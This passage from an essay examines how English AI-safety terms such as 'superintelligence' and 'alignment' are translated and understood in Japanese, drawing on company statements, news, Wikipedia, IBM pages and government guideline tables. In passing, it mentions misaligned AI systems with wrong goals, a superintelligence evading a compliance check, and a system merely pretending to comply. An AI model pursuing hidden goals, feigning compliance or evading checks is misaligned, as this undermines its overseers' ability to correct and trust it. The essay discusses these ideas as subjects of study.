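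Son has mostly presented ASI as a business opportunity. Fortune (2024) called it his "new obsession" after a run of poor investments and a return to profit. In the speech that the Japan Times covered, he said chips from SoftBank's subsidiary Arm would support robots and data centres that cure cancer, clean houses and play with children. A year later, in SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*, he traced the ambition to a picture of a computer chip he kept under his pillow in his youth, and wrote that intelligence surpassing that of humans was close to becoming a reality.

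SoftBank Group now aims to become the leading "platform provider" for ASI. In the company's *Message from Chairman & CEO*, Son also adds to the definition of ASI, writing that it "must be more than high intelligence". He says that it must work in harmony with human reason and morality, and that readers should understand it as a more human-centred intelligence, guided by wisdom.

This addition takes Son further from Bostrom than the multiples do. If ASI is moral by definition, a system that greatly outperformed people and wiped them out would not count as ASI, and the definition would obscure the question of how to give such a system acceptable goals. A more charitable reading is that "must" states a design requirement, in which case Son is asking for something like value alignment. But the passage presents harmony with human morality as part of what ASI is, and a reader would not learn from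 it that researchers regard achieving that harmony as an unsolved problem.

### A statement, a dialogue and an accord

Three public documents from 2025 and 2026 brought the English word "superintelligence" to a much larger audience. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be done "safely and controllably". The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry.

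English-language journalists disagreed about what the statement would prohibit. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) explained superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans, which is close to Bostrom's definition. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) replaced the term with AGI, which it described as AI able to perform many tasks better than humans. A Japanese journalist working from the second report would naturally have written *han'yō jinkō chinō* for AGI, and readers would have thought the signatories wanted to stop AI at or below the human level. *Chō-chinō* would have been accurate, but it is unclear which word most Japanese newspapers used.

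In September 2026 the English term acquired a second meaning. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would call AI "Super Intelligence" from then on. A week later he signed an executive order that makes this the federal government's preferred term in official documents, according to Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, under which "Super Intelligence" and "SI" cover exactly the technologies that US law already classes as artificial intelligence. This includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, so an ordinary spam filter would seem to qualify. The order also asks for a proposed statutory definition, which could change the existing one, so the term may not keep this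 meaning.

Spelling helps English readers a little, because "Super Intelligence" has a space and capitals and "superintelligence" normally has neither. Kanji cannot show either difference, and *chō-chinō* is a correct translation of both. It also reproduces Trump's substitution exactly, replacing "artificial" with "super" before *chinō*. Katakana would distinguish the two meanings only if writers agreed to put the optional dot between *sūpā* and *interijensu* for one and omit it for the other.

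On 25 September the White House announced that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on "super intelligence" (SI) as a new name for AI and on regular talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the official US title for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". An article on the Japanese technology site ASCII, *AIではなく“SI”、米中首脳が新呼称で合意？* ("'SI', not AI: have the US and Chinese leaders agreed on a new name?"), keeps the abbreviation and calls the talks 米中SI対話 (Bei-Chū SI taiwa, "US–China SI dialogue").

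ASCII describes SI as a new label for what people already called AI, not a new stage of the technology. It describes ASI as a future AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence, and says the fear that ASI could threaten humanity's survival underlies many of the calls to slow AI development. ASCII warns that readers will easily confuse the two if translators render SI as *chō-chinō*, and recommends treating SI as the Trump administration's own name for AI.

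The question mark in ASCII's headline was justified because, as ASCII points out, the Chinese announcement kept using 人工智能 (réngōng zhìnéng, "artificial intelligence"). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", which does not amount to adopting it. According to an automatically generated answer on Mint's page, the new term reflects both leaders' views of how the technology is evolving. ASCII was trying to prevent exactly this misunderstanding.

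On 29 September, the day of the executive order, Trump and the heads of six large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* says that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments to strong internal controls. The accord does not yet appear to have a standard Japanese name. A headline about an accord on *chō-chinō* would suggest that the companies had made rules for machines beyond human ability, when the subject is AI in general. Leaving SI in Latin letters, as ASCII does, would avoid this if the article explained the letters, since SI and ASI are easy to mix up.

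If *chō-chinō* spreads as a name for SI, the 2025 statement will be harder to report, because a demand to prohibit *chō-chinō* would sound like a demand to prohibit AI. The longer *jinkō chō-chinō* would then be the safer choice. *Jinkō* ("artificial") looked almost redundant before September 2026, but it now distinguishes the two meanings.

### Cleverness and control

A newcomer who works out *chō-chinō* correctly will think of a mind much cleverer than a human one, but needs a further argument to understand the control problem. Bostrom compares humanity to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves because people have cleverer brains. Humanity's fate would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Humanity's one advantage is that it moves first and might be able to set the starting conditions. The comparison is alarming only if one also accepts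 that a very capable system could have goals that people would hate. Son's goldfish is in an even worse position than the gorilla, but he used it to convey the size of the gap in intelligence, and a listener could come away impressed and not at all worried.

The English word "superintelligence" doesn't contain that argument either. Yudkowsky and Soares make it in the full-sentence title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and use "Superintelligent AI" only in the subtitle. Their publisher's description also raises the question of whether such a machine would want to wipe out humanity, or want anything at all. The Future of Life Institute's statement expresses the concern with the words "safely and controllably". These words are easy to translate, and any faithful Japanese version would show readers that control is in doubt, whichever noun the translator chose for superintelligence.

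*Chō-chinō* rightly leaves open whether people can control a superintelligence, which is in dispute. A term such as 制御不能AI (seigyo funō AI, "uncontrollable AI") would put the danger into the noun by assuming they can't, which would repeat SoftBank's mistake in the opposite direction.

The clarity of *chō-chinō* may be a drawback, however. Readers immediately understand it as a very clever machine and have little reason to look further, whereas those new to ASI have to look it up, and may find either ASCII's account of a possible threat to human survival or SoftBank's of a wise and moral helper.

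## Words for alignment

"Alignment" was still a new name for an AI problem when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. According to a LessWrong discussion, *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the term goes back to "the value alignment problem", a phrase the computer scientist Stuart Russell used in an essay that November. In another thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, recalls that Russell suggested the word to MIRI in 2014, before anyone was using it in public, and that MIRI chose "AI alignment" over the longer phrase. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the term to a paper on corrigibility that Soares co-wrote the same year.

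English speakers took several years to settle on "alignment". Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in the field, still preferred "AI control" in 2016. "Alignment" became popular in 2018, when a newsletter and then an online forum used it in their names, and English Wikipedia's editors adopted it in April 2020. Kurahone was therefore translating Bostrom before the English term was settled.

The LessWrong wiki page *AI alignment* explains the word by comparing an AI system to a rocket that its builders have to point in a particular direction. The page objects to "control problem" because that name suggests that the rocket already points the wrong way and people must wrestle with it, although in both images only the machine has to adapt.

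"Alignment" can also describe something mutual. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a 1976 paper by the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt, who used the word in two senses. People align their actions with one another to do something together, and they use apologies and excuses to bring their conduct back into line with what their culture expects. The post equates the second sense with the one in AI. English speakers can still use the first, and Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, argues that humanity should also align itself with AI's needs. Unlike the English word, some of the possible Japanese words specify who should adapt to whom.

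### Intentions and values

"Alignment" can mean that an AI system pursues its user's goals or that it acts in accordance with human values. If a swindler asks for letters that will persuade pensioners to hand over their savings, a system aligned in the first sense will write good letters, while one aligned in the second will refuse. Researchers often call the first sense intent alignment, to distinguish it from value alignment. The essay *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes the names "aimability" and "goalcraft" for roughly these two problems, and argues that almost all technical work on alignment concerns the first.

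The usual Japanese word for alignment, the katakana loanword アライメント (araimento), covers both, and Japanese definitions often don't distinguish them. *The ABCs of AI Alignment* (2025), a beginner's guide on the programmers' site Zenn, defines the field as making an AI system's goals and behaviour consistent with human intentions and values. *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説* ("OpenAI explains how it measures AI safety"), an undated report on the news site GIGAZINE, mentions intentions and safety. Neither definition settles what the system should do about the swindler's letters.

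Writers who need the distinction can put another word before アライメント (araimento, "alignment"). *AI Alignment as Legal Science*, an undated preprint by Okamoto, lists 価値アライメント (kachi araimento, "value alignment") among its keywords. The added word suits Okamoto's argument that natural science is neutral about values and so cannot complete alignment without law, philosophy and the social sciences.

### The loanword and its older meanings

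*Araimento* drops the first "n" of the English word. A second spelling, アラインメント (*arainmento*), keeps it, which helps readers who know English recognize the verb "align". IBM's *LLM アライメントとは* ("What is LLM [large language model] alignment?"), an undated page that cites a paper from late 2025, contains both spellings. *Araimento* is in the title, and *arainmento* is in a sentence about how a misaligned model could in theory start a nuclear war.

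Japanese drivers, programmers and biologists all used the loanword before AI researchers did. Drivers know it from ホイールアライメント (hoīru araimento, "wheel alignment"). When a car pulls to one side, a mechanic measures the wheel angles, compares them with the manufacturer's figures and resets them. This is a fairly good guide to the AI sense, because the fault shows when the driver stops correcting it, and the mechanic adjusts the car to suit the driver rather than the other way round. The comparison is limited because human values have no equivalent of the manufacturer's figures. IBM calls defining the goal one of the hardest parts of alignment.

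For programmers, the word refers to where data sits in a computer's memory. Many processors read a four-byte number most efficiently when it starts at an address divisible by four, so software leaves small gaps to keep numbers at such addresses. A programmer who starts from this sense will expect a fixed technical rule that a compiler can apply automatically. Biologists, who often use the longer spelling, align two gene sequences by writing them side by side and inserting gaps until the matching stretches line up. The result mainly shows how similar the sequences are. Neither sequence is the standard for the other, so this sense doesn't suggest an AI system adapting to people.

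The word has another sense in role-playing games. In *Dungeons & Dragons*, a character's alignment is their moral outlook, on one axis from law to chaos and on another from good to evil. Language Log's *Alignment* (2025) suggests that the game helped to spread the English word. Some Japanese players know the loanword from such games and might guess that AI alignment is about whether a machine is good or evil. This sense is closer to value alignment than the other three are, but it has little to do with following instructions.

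Newcomers without this background learn very little from the word *araimento*. In the Zenn guide, a cartoon rabbit complains that the word sounds difficult, according to the site's machine translation into English. The rabbit is fictional, so its complaint only shows how the writer expected beginners to react. The English word may not be much clearer to English speakers. One commenter on the Language Log post associated alignment with new tyres, and another pointed out that garages align the wheels.

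### Saying "aligned" and "misaligned"

The verb "to align" is *araimento suru*, and "aligned" is its passive, アライメントされた (*araimento sareta*, "alignment-done"). IBM uses this form, in the longer spelling, to describe language models that refuse harmful requests.

Literally, *araimento sareta* describes a model that somebody has put through alignment. It refers to the model's history, whereas "aligned" in English can also describe the goals the model has now. A model can go through alignment training and still end up with the wrong goals. Even when the training succeeds, its effect may not last. IBM reports that further training on a harmless set of school mathematics problems can seriously weaken a model's alignment. In both cases, the model would still be *araimento sareta* in the literal sense.

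Writers can translate "misaligned" by borrowing the English noun as ミスアライメント (misuaraimento, "misalignment"), which engineers already use for machine shafts. But *misu* is also an everyday Japanese word for a mistake, so a newcomer may think of a slip someone made during alignment rather than a system with its own goals. The noun is also not easy to turn into an adjective.

IBM's sentence about nuclear war avoids this problem by using アラインメントがずれている (arainmento ga zurete iru, "the alignment is off"), which a driver might also say about a car's wheels. This is probably the clearest way to say "misaligned" with the loanword, although *zureru* usually suggests a small displacement.

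Other writers switch to a native word for "misalignment". GIGAZINE introduces *araimento* at the start of its report and later calls OpenAI's misalignment flags 不整合フラグ (fuseigō furagu, "inconsistency flags"). OpenAI tracks these flags during training to catch new kinds of bad behaviour. Unlike "alignment" and "misalignment", *araimento* and *fuseigō* have no part in common, so a reader could easily think that the flags mark inconsistent data.

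### Native candidates

The table applies the four tests to five native words that could translate "alignment" and to the two spellings of the loanword. The verdicts are judgements based on ordinary usage, not on tests with readers.

| Form | Who adapts to whom | Transparent? | Distinct in a search? | Verb and negative | Misleading association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *araimento* | Left open | No | Yes, with "AI" in front | Good verb, awkward negative | A mechanical setting |
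| *arainmento* | Left open | No | Yes, with "AI" in front, but it splits the results | Good verb, awkward negative | Comparing gene sequences |
| 整合 (seigō, "orderly fit") | Usually the AI system to a standard | Partly | No | Both good | Freedom from contradiction |
| 調和 (chōwa, "harmony") | Each to the other | Partly | No | Both good | Getting on pleasantly |
| 一致 (itchi, "agreement") | Nobody in particular | Partly | No | Both good | Identical goals |
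| 調整 (chōsei, "adjustment") | The AI system to whoever adjusts it | Partly | No | Good verb, no exact negative | Routine tuning |
| 整列 (seiretsu, "lining up") | Each item to a common line | No | No | Good verb, awkward negative | Queues and sorting |

*Seigō* is the strongest alternative to the loanword. Wikipedia's *「AIアライメント」の版間の差分* ("Differences between versions of 'AI alignment'") compares two versions of the Japanese article from 2023. One translates "aligned AI system" with *seigō shita*, "that fits", and "misaligned" with a phrase for lacking *seigō*. IBM more often uses the passive, *seigō sareta*, "that someone has made to fit". The Wikipedia form doesn't specify how the system came to fit, so it can describe the system's present goals in a way that *araimento sareta* can't.

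*Seigō* can be misleading as a translation of "alignment" because Japanese speakers already use it, usually as *seigōsei*, to mean consistency, such as that of an accountant's figures or a witness's statements. Kurahone also used it for "coherent" in "coherent extrapolated volition". An AI system that always pursued only the goal of making paperclips would be consistent in this sense without being aligned. The risk of confusion is small when the sentence mentions human values, but "a *seigō* AI" by itself could mean one that never contradicts itself.

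DiQt's *alignment problem*, an online dictionary entry last updated on 8 December 2025, deals with this by adding the word for "value". Its example sentence translates "the alignment problem" as 価値整合性問題 (kachi seigōsei mondai, "value-consistency problem"), so the reader knows what the system has to be consistent with. But the English sentence doesn't contain "value", and the longer term excludes intent alignment. The entry also restricts the problem to superintelligent AI, whereas Russell wrote in slides for a talk that value alignment is needed "even for subintelligent systems in human environments".

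DiQt's definition uses *itchi* for values that agree with humanity's interests, and IBM uses the negative, *fuitchi*, for misalignment with them. *Itchi* also describes matching fingerprints and unanimous votes, so it can mislead by suggesting that the system should have the same goals as a person. If two people both want the last seat on a train, their shared goal puts them in conflict, whereas an aligned assistant would want its user to have the seat.

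*Chōsei* ("adjustment") makes it clear that the AI is what adapts. GIGAZINE defines alignment as adjusting an AI system's behaviour and goals to suit human intentions and safety. The word works well in an explanation like this, but it is too broad as a name. Engineers adjust many things, and the Japanese for "fine-tuning" is often 微調整 (*bichōsei*, "slight adjustment"), even though fine-tuning can make a model better at chess or worse at refusing to help with crimes. *Chōsei* also lacks a proper negative, because an unadjusted system is not the same as a badly adjusted one.

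*Seiretsu* is the most literal translation and looks like the least promising. It describes pupils lining up in a schoolyard or passengers on a station platform, and in computing it means sorting. IBM's Japanese article uses it once, for the "lined-up behaviour" that written instructions can encourage in a model. But Korean readers regularly see the same word. The Korean version of the article, *LLM 정렬이란 무엇인가요?*, translates "alignment" as 정렬 (jeongnyeol, "lining up"), the Korean reading of the same two characters. The Chinese version, *什么是 LLM 对齐？*, uses 对齐 (duìqí, "to line up evenly"), which is also the command for aligning text in a word processor.

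The Chinese *duìqí* and Korean *jeongnyeol* are no more transparent than *seiretsu*, but IBM's translators use them far more consistently. For "misaligned" and "misalignment", the Chinese version puts a negative in front of *duìqí*, and the Korean version nearly always negates *jeongnyeol*. The Japanese page uses at least six expressions for these two words, including *fuitchi*, *fuseigō*, 誤整合 (go-seigō, "mistaken fit") and *arainmento ga zurete iru*, so a reader could think they were different faults. It also switches to *chōsei* in one phrase for alignment methods.

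Careless translation may explain some of the variety on IBM's page. The Korean and Chinese versions describe alignment training as a thin layer of censorship over the model, but the Japanese version describes it as a layer of detection. The variety is therefore poor evidence that Japanese writers in general are so undecided, though it does show what can happen when a translator has no settled word to use.

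*Chōwa* (harmony) has the least support of the five, and none of these Japanese texts uses it to translate "alignment". It suggests that both sides adapt, as Degroot would like. But people can live in harmony by staying out of each other's business, and that would not make an AI system do what anyone intended.

The other wording in the Wikipedia comparison goes to the opposite extreme. It gives three names for the field: *araimento*, the AI control problem and AIの調教技術 (AI no chōkyō gijutsu, "techniques for taming AI"). *Chōkyō* is the training of horses and circus animals, in which the animal does all the adapting. The article defines the aim as stopping AI from running wild and harming people. The LessWrong wiki's editors disliked "control problem" because it suggests this kind of struggle. This picture also leaves out AI systems that are docile but have misunderstood what their users want.

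Unlike these words, 方向づけ (hōkōzuke, "giving a direction") would keep the image of the rocket. It also makes clear who does the pointing. However, teachers and managers already use it for guiding people, so it would be as hard to search for as the others.

### What Japanese writers use

The Japan Alignment Conference took place in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023, according to its *Event details*. There, British and American alignment researchers met Japanese AI researchers and entrepreneurs. The hosts were Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and Araya, a Japanese company that works on AI and neuroscience. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* reports a lot of discussion about how badly "alignment" translates into Japanese. Participants thought the poor translation made it harder to grasp the idea of a "misaligned" system and might slow the growth of an alignment community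 in Japan.

Conjecture doesn't record which translations the participants discussed. They all spoke English, with varying fluency, so they were comparing the Japanese with a word they already knew. But the first complaint is consistent with Japanese grammar, since the loanword works worst for "misaligned".

A LessWrong user asked *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?* (2023) in English and Japanese. The Japanese version uses *AI araimento* without an explanation. The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese association, later used the same word in its registered Japanese name. Takahashi (2024), who heads ALIGN, introduced the association to a forum on AI governance on 30 June 2024.

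ALIGN director Hayashi (2025) uses *araimento* throughout *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("New horizons for AI alignment"). He argues that alignment is inseparable from politics and always raises the question 誰にとってのアライメントか (dare ni totte no araimento ka, "alignment for whom?"). He expects alignment for the United States and for China to take priority. The loanword suits this question because it doesn't imply an answer, whereas *chōsei*, for example, would suggest that the answer is whoever does the adjusting.

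ALIGN's members use a different word, "symbiosis", for a relationship in which both sides adapt. *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (Yamakawa, 2026) announces a group within the network that will work toward humans and AI systems living together and protecting each other's well-being. Tohoku University's *AI共生社会研究部門* ("Research division for a society in symbiosis with AI") separates the two terms in a similar way. Its Japanese name contains 共生 (kyōsei, "living together"), and its list of activities includes "AI *araimento*/safety research".

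Japanese researchers also use the English word for quite different engineering projects. *AI alignment language* (Tamori, Yoshizawa and Mogi, 2024), presented at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's annual conference, describes a programming language called Align, which developers would use to state an AI system's goals and the ethical rules for its decisions. The language was still at the design stage, and its designers had not worked out how to represent the diversity of human values or how a system should respond to unknown situations.

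Keio University's *Avoiding AI Blunders* (2026), a press release of 30 March, announces an "add-on alignment technology" by Masaki Inoue and Yuya Miyaoka. Their external filter, inspired by collision avoidance, adjusts a model's output to meet chosen norms and values without further training of the model. Whether this counts as alignment is debatable, because the filter changes the model's output but not its goals. The Japanese word *chōsei* ("adjustment") would describe it exactly.

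Japanese texts sometimes use the same term for different things. Wikipedia and IBM both divide alignment into 外部アライメント (gaibu araimento, "outer alignment") and 内部アライメント (naibu araimento, "inner alignment"). In the Wikipedia article, outer alignment means specifying the right objective, and inner alignment means making sure the system adopts it. IBM uses the terms for stages of training. Its outer methods correct a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and its inner methods build human values into that first round of learning. IBM's Korean and Chinese versions make the same distinction, so translation did not cause the confusion.

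It is unclear which words for alignment the Japanese editions of Russell's *Human Compatible* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* use. Both books discuss the problem at length, so these editions might show whether translators favoured a native word before the loanword spread.

*Araimento* appears to be the dominant form now, based on nine Japanese sources, but nobody seems to have published a count of usage. Eight of the nine use this shorter spelling in their name for the field (the LessWrong question, Wikipedia, Okamoto, Hayashi, ALIGN's registered name, Tohoku University, GIGAZINE and IBM), and DiQt is the exception. Nine is a very small sample, and two of the eight come from the same network. A search for *araimento* would also miss anyone who writes only *seigō*, and a search for *seigō* would return so many pages about data consistency that their work would be hard to find. "Misaligned" has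 no comparably dominant translation, and both GIGAZINE and IBM use *fuseigō* for it even though they call the field *araimento*.

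## Alignment in Japanese ethics principles, law and government documents

The idea of alignment had reached Japanese professional bodies by 2017, six years before participants at the Tokyo conference complained about its Japanese translation. It arrived in two English documents on AI ethics. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international engineering association, released the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016. A month later, the Future of Life Institute released the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, one of which is called "Value Alignment".

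### Harmony in 2017

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence held a public debate on both documents at its annual conference on 24 May 2017, and about half the audience came from outside the society. In its account of the event, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2017) translated *Ethically Aligned Design* as 倫理的に調和したデザイン (rinri-teki ni chōwa shita dezain, "ethically harmonized design"). *Chōwa* had therefore been used to translate "aligned" by 2017, although it has little support as a name for the alignment field.

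The English title describes how engineers should work, with ethics as the standard for their designs. In one place the society replaced the last word with システム (shisutemu, "system"), which makes the harmony a property of the finished machine. This is closer to what alignment researchers mean, but it was probably a mistake, since the rest of the account uses "design".

Under principle 10 of the Asilomar list, designers should ensure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous AI systems align with human values for as long as the systems operate. The Japanese version linked from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* page may title this principle 価値観の調和 (kachikan no chōwa, "harmony of values"), though this wording is unconfirmed. If it is right, Japanese readers saw *chōwa* in both documents and would have had no reason to connect either document with the later term *araimento*.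 *Kachikan* usually means a person's outlook on what matters in life.

The researchers who signed the principles meant something more technical. Conn (2017), in *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?*, interviewed several of them for the institute. Russell compared the problem to that of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and family as a result. Anca Dragan, Russell's colleague at Berkeley, said robots would "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do" rather than revolt. Her approach was to build systems that are uncertain about their objectives and treat what people do and say as evidence of what those people really want.

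Other signatories raised questions that engineers can't answer alone. Stefano Ermon pointed out that people from different cultures will disagree about what the values are, and Roman Yampolskiy added that even shared values change. On the wording, Yoshua Bengio thought "assured" was too strong a promise, and Toby Walsh wanted to delete "highly" because simple autonomous systems need aligning too. The principle is a single sentence that contains none of this, so a reader who saw only that sentence, in either language, could easily read it as just a worthy aim and miss the Midas problem.

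The Future of Life Institute also published *AI Open Letter Japanese* (2017), a translation, dated 31 October, of an earlier letter on research priorities. It states the problem in a sentence that any adult can understand, though the grammar is stiff: わたしたちがAIに望むことをAIシステムはせねばなりません (watashi-tachi ga AI ni nozomu koto o AI shisutemu wa seneba narimasen, "AI systems must do what we want of AI"). The sentence comes close to defining intent alignment without using a noun for alignment.

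The translation is not especially polished. Its heading calls the text a 公開質問状 (kōkai shitsumonjō, "public letter of questions"), the kind of letter campaigners send to a politician to demand answers. The letter presents the research as a joint effort of many fields, including economics, law, philosophy and computer security. Despite its rough wording, the translation shows that a Japanese writer in 2017 could explain the technical aim without a special term. However, readers cannot search for a sentence-long explanation as they would for a name.

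### Three kinds of ethics

At the May debate, Ema Arisa of the University of Tokyo roughly classified "AI and ethics" into research ethics, AI ethics and ethical AI. Research ethics covers researchers' responsibilities and misconduct, and applies to every science. AI ethics covers AI's effects on society and the rules for developing it. Ethical AI means systems that themselves behave morally, and Ema described building them as a way to reconsider what rights and autonomy are. She placed the IEEE and Future of Life Institute documents under AI ethics.

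Value alignment doesn't fit this scheme well. It concerns how a system behaves, so it sounds like ethical AI, but Ema presented ethical AI as a way to raise philosophical questions, while Dragan was trying to get a machine to work out what people want. Intent alignment has no place in the scheme, because a system that faithfully served its user's goals might not behave morally. Ema was introducing a debate about the society's ethics committee and had no particular reason to include intent alignment. But her audience heard the Asilomar principles described as one ethics document among several.

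The preamble to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's *Ethical Guidelines* (2017) warns that AI could harm society through "abuse or misuse", and asks researchers to follow their consciences. On this view, the danger comes from the people who build or use AI. Ema classed the guidelines mainly as research ethics.

Unlike the others, the ninth guideline, headed 人工知能への倫理遵守の要請 (jinkō chinō e no rinri junshu no yōsei, "a request that AI comply with ethics"), places a requirement on AI itself. Before an AI system can become a member of society, or something like one, it must be able to follow the guidelines as well as the society's human members do. This amounts to a requirement for value alignment, though the guideline doesn't use the term. However, "compliance" suggests knowing the rules and agreeing to follow them, as an employee would. The guideline doesn't explain how engineers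 would produce such a system or distinguish it from one that was only pretending to comply.

### The ministry's comparison table

In August 2019 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) published a table comparing its own AI guidelines with those of other bodies. The Japanese version covers nine documents, including the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's guidelines, which the English version, *Comparison of AI guidelines*, omits. The table has a column for each document and a row for each theme. MIC labelled the themes collectively 尊重すべき価値 (sonchō subeki kachi, "values to be respected"), so the table presents even technical requirements as values.

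The row labels are the ministry's own. They show how its officials understood the Asilomar principles:

| Asilomar principle | What it asks for | MIC's row |
|---|---|---|
| 10, Value Alignment | Goals and behaviour that align with human values | Human dignity |
| 11, Human Values | Compatibility with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity | Human dignity |
| 16, Human Control | People choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI | Human intervention and controllability |
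| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict controls on AI that rapidly improves or copies itself | Safety |
| 23, Common Good | Superintelligence only in the service of all humanity | Diversity and inclusiveness |

The row for 人間の尊厳 (ningen no songen, "human dignity") lists value alignment alongside MIC's own 倫理の原則 (rinri no gensoku, "principle of ethics"). Under that principle, developers should respect dignity and autonomy, consult bioethics when AI connects to the human brain, and take steps against discrimination caused by biased training data. The row does not cover machines that pursue the wrong goal.

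Human Control went into the row for 制御可能性 (seigyo kanōsei, "controllability"), where MIC's own principle is much more technical. It encourages developers to test a system in a laboratory or another closed environment before release. They should also consider whether people, or other trustworthy AI systems, can supervise it effectively and, if necessary, shut it down, disconnect it or repair it. Corrigibility is a related but different property. The ministry therefore recognized a technical problem in keeping AI under control, but didn't treat value alignment as part of it.

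It could have done so, because several entries appear in more than one row, but value alignment appears only under dignity. MIC put its principle of ethics under both dignity and fairness, and listed a promise of robust and reliable technology by the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits, under both dignity and security.

Alignment did not clearly fit in the safety row either. MIC's own principle of safety covers injury or damage that AI causes through actuators, the parts that let a computer move things. The English version gives automatic braking as an example of a safeguard. A program with the wrong goals and no moving parts would hardly fall under this principle, although MIC did include self-improving AI in the same row.

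None of this shows that the Japanese language was to blame. MIC left principle 10 in English, but it did the same with every foreign principle in the table, so this does not suggest that "alignment" gave its officials special trouble. The ministry separated Value Alignment from Safety and Human Control, but the Future of Life Institute's English text, which the officials were working from, had already put all three under the heading "Ethics and Values".

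The principles MIC left out may matter more than where it put principle 10. The Japanese table omits four of the 23 Asilomar principles, two of which concern the goals and funding of research. The others are number 19, which warns against assuming that AI capabilities have an upper limit, and number 21, which calls for planning against catastrophic or existential risks. Without them, the list looks much more like a general code of conduct, regardless of how "alignment" is translated.

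University teachers have also presented the principles as ethics. Hiroshima University's slides for a class in May 2024 are titled AIと倫理 (AI to rinri, "AI and ethics"), and the keywords include the Asilomar principles and AI脅威論 (AI kyōi-ron, "the theory that AI is a threat"). A slide on whether AI is a threat cites Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity and Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's study of jobs that computers might take over. Neither is about a system with the wrong goals. This is only one class, but the grouping still seemed natural to its teacher seven years after the debate.

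### Okamoto's case for law

In a preprint whose latest references date from 2024, Okamoto places alignment partly within law. Okamoto says that alignment has no established definition and proposes defining it as making an AI system 人間の意図した目標や社会規範に沿う (ningen no ito shita mokuhyō ya shakai kihan ni sou, "go along with the goals humans intended and with social norms"). This wording expresses "align" without katakana, using the everyday verb *sou*, which Japanese speakers also use for walking along a river or keeping to a policy.

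Okamoto's argument that natural science can't complete alignment by itself rests on the second half of this definition, because social norms involve values.

This is persuasive for value alignment. It doesn't apply to intent alignment, where the target is whatever the user or designer meant and need not involve social norms. Okamoto considers a definition without social norms and rejects it as too narrow. He says that if a user tells an AI system to do something illegal and it obeys, a lawyer could not call this a success. The swindler's letters to pensioners would be an example.

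That is a good reason to want more than intent alignment, but it doesn't make intent alignment a legal problem. Engineers would still have to find out how to make a system reliably pursue any goal, and a system that disregarded its user's instructions could just as easily disregard the penal code. Okamoto might reply that deciding whose intentions count when a designer and a user disagree is a question of values, which is true, but answering that question wouldn't solve the engineering problem.

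Okamoto also finds ethics an unsatisfactory basis for alignment. As a child he once asked somebody in a hospital waiting room to stop smoking, and his parent apologized profusely for his rudeness. The hospital had put out ashtrays, so by the standards of the time the smoker had done nothing wrong. He writes that nobody can say when it became unethical to smoke in a hospital, whereas anyone can look up when a law against smoking took effect. If researchers build one set of ethical views into a system, many users will hold different ones. Many acts are also illegal without being unethical, so a system trained only on ethics could break the law constantly.

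As a remedy, Okamoto proposes what he calls a compliance architecture, in which part of the AI system would check whether an output or action was lawful before the system proceeded. An image generator, for example, would compare each new picture with those in its training data and release it only if there was no possibility that it would count as similar to any of them under copyright law. Training this component would take far more examples than court cases have provided, so Okamoto wants experts to produce them in bulk, and proposes a regular payment to members of the public who contribute data.

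Like Keio University's add-on filter, this would check a model's output without changing its goals. Okamoto mentions in passing that failed alignment could threaten humanity's survival, but his worked example is copyright. Such a check would be useful for copyright but not much help against a superintelligence trying to evade it. He also says that Japanese legal scholarship had not previously covered alignment, so his paper is better evidence of what one lawyer wanted than of how the profession used the word.

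### Safety in katakana

Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024, is called AIセーフティ・インスティテュート (AI sēfuti insutityūto, "AI Safety Institute"). The name uses katakana even though Japanese has an everyday word for safety, 安全 (anzen, "safety"). One likely reason is that the government wanted the name to match those of the British and American institutes.

*Anzen* can also mean security. The fifth of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2017 guidelines is headed 安全性 (anzensei, "safeness"), but MIC's Japanese table gives its English name as "Security". MIC used *anzen* for its own principle of safety and the loanword セキュリティ (sekyuriti, "security") for protection against attacks. The loanword *sēfuti* avoids this ambiguity. This became more useful in 2025, when the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name of its own institute. A Japanese journalist could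 report the change by replacing one loanword with another, whereas *anzen* would have needed an explanation.

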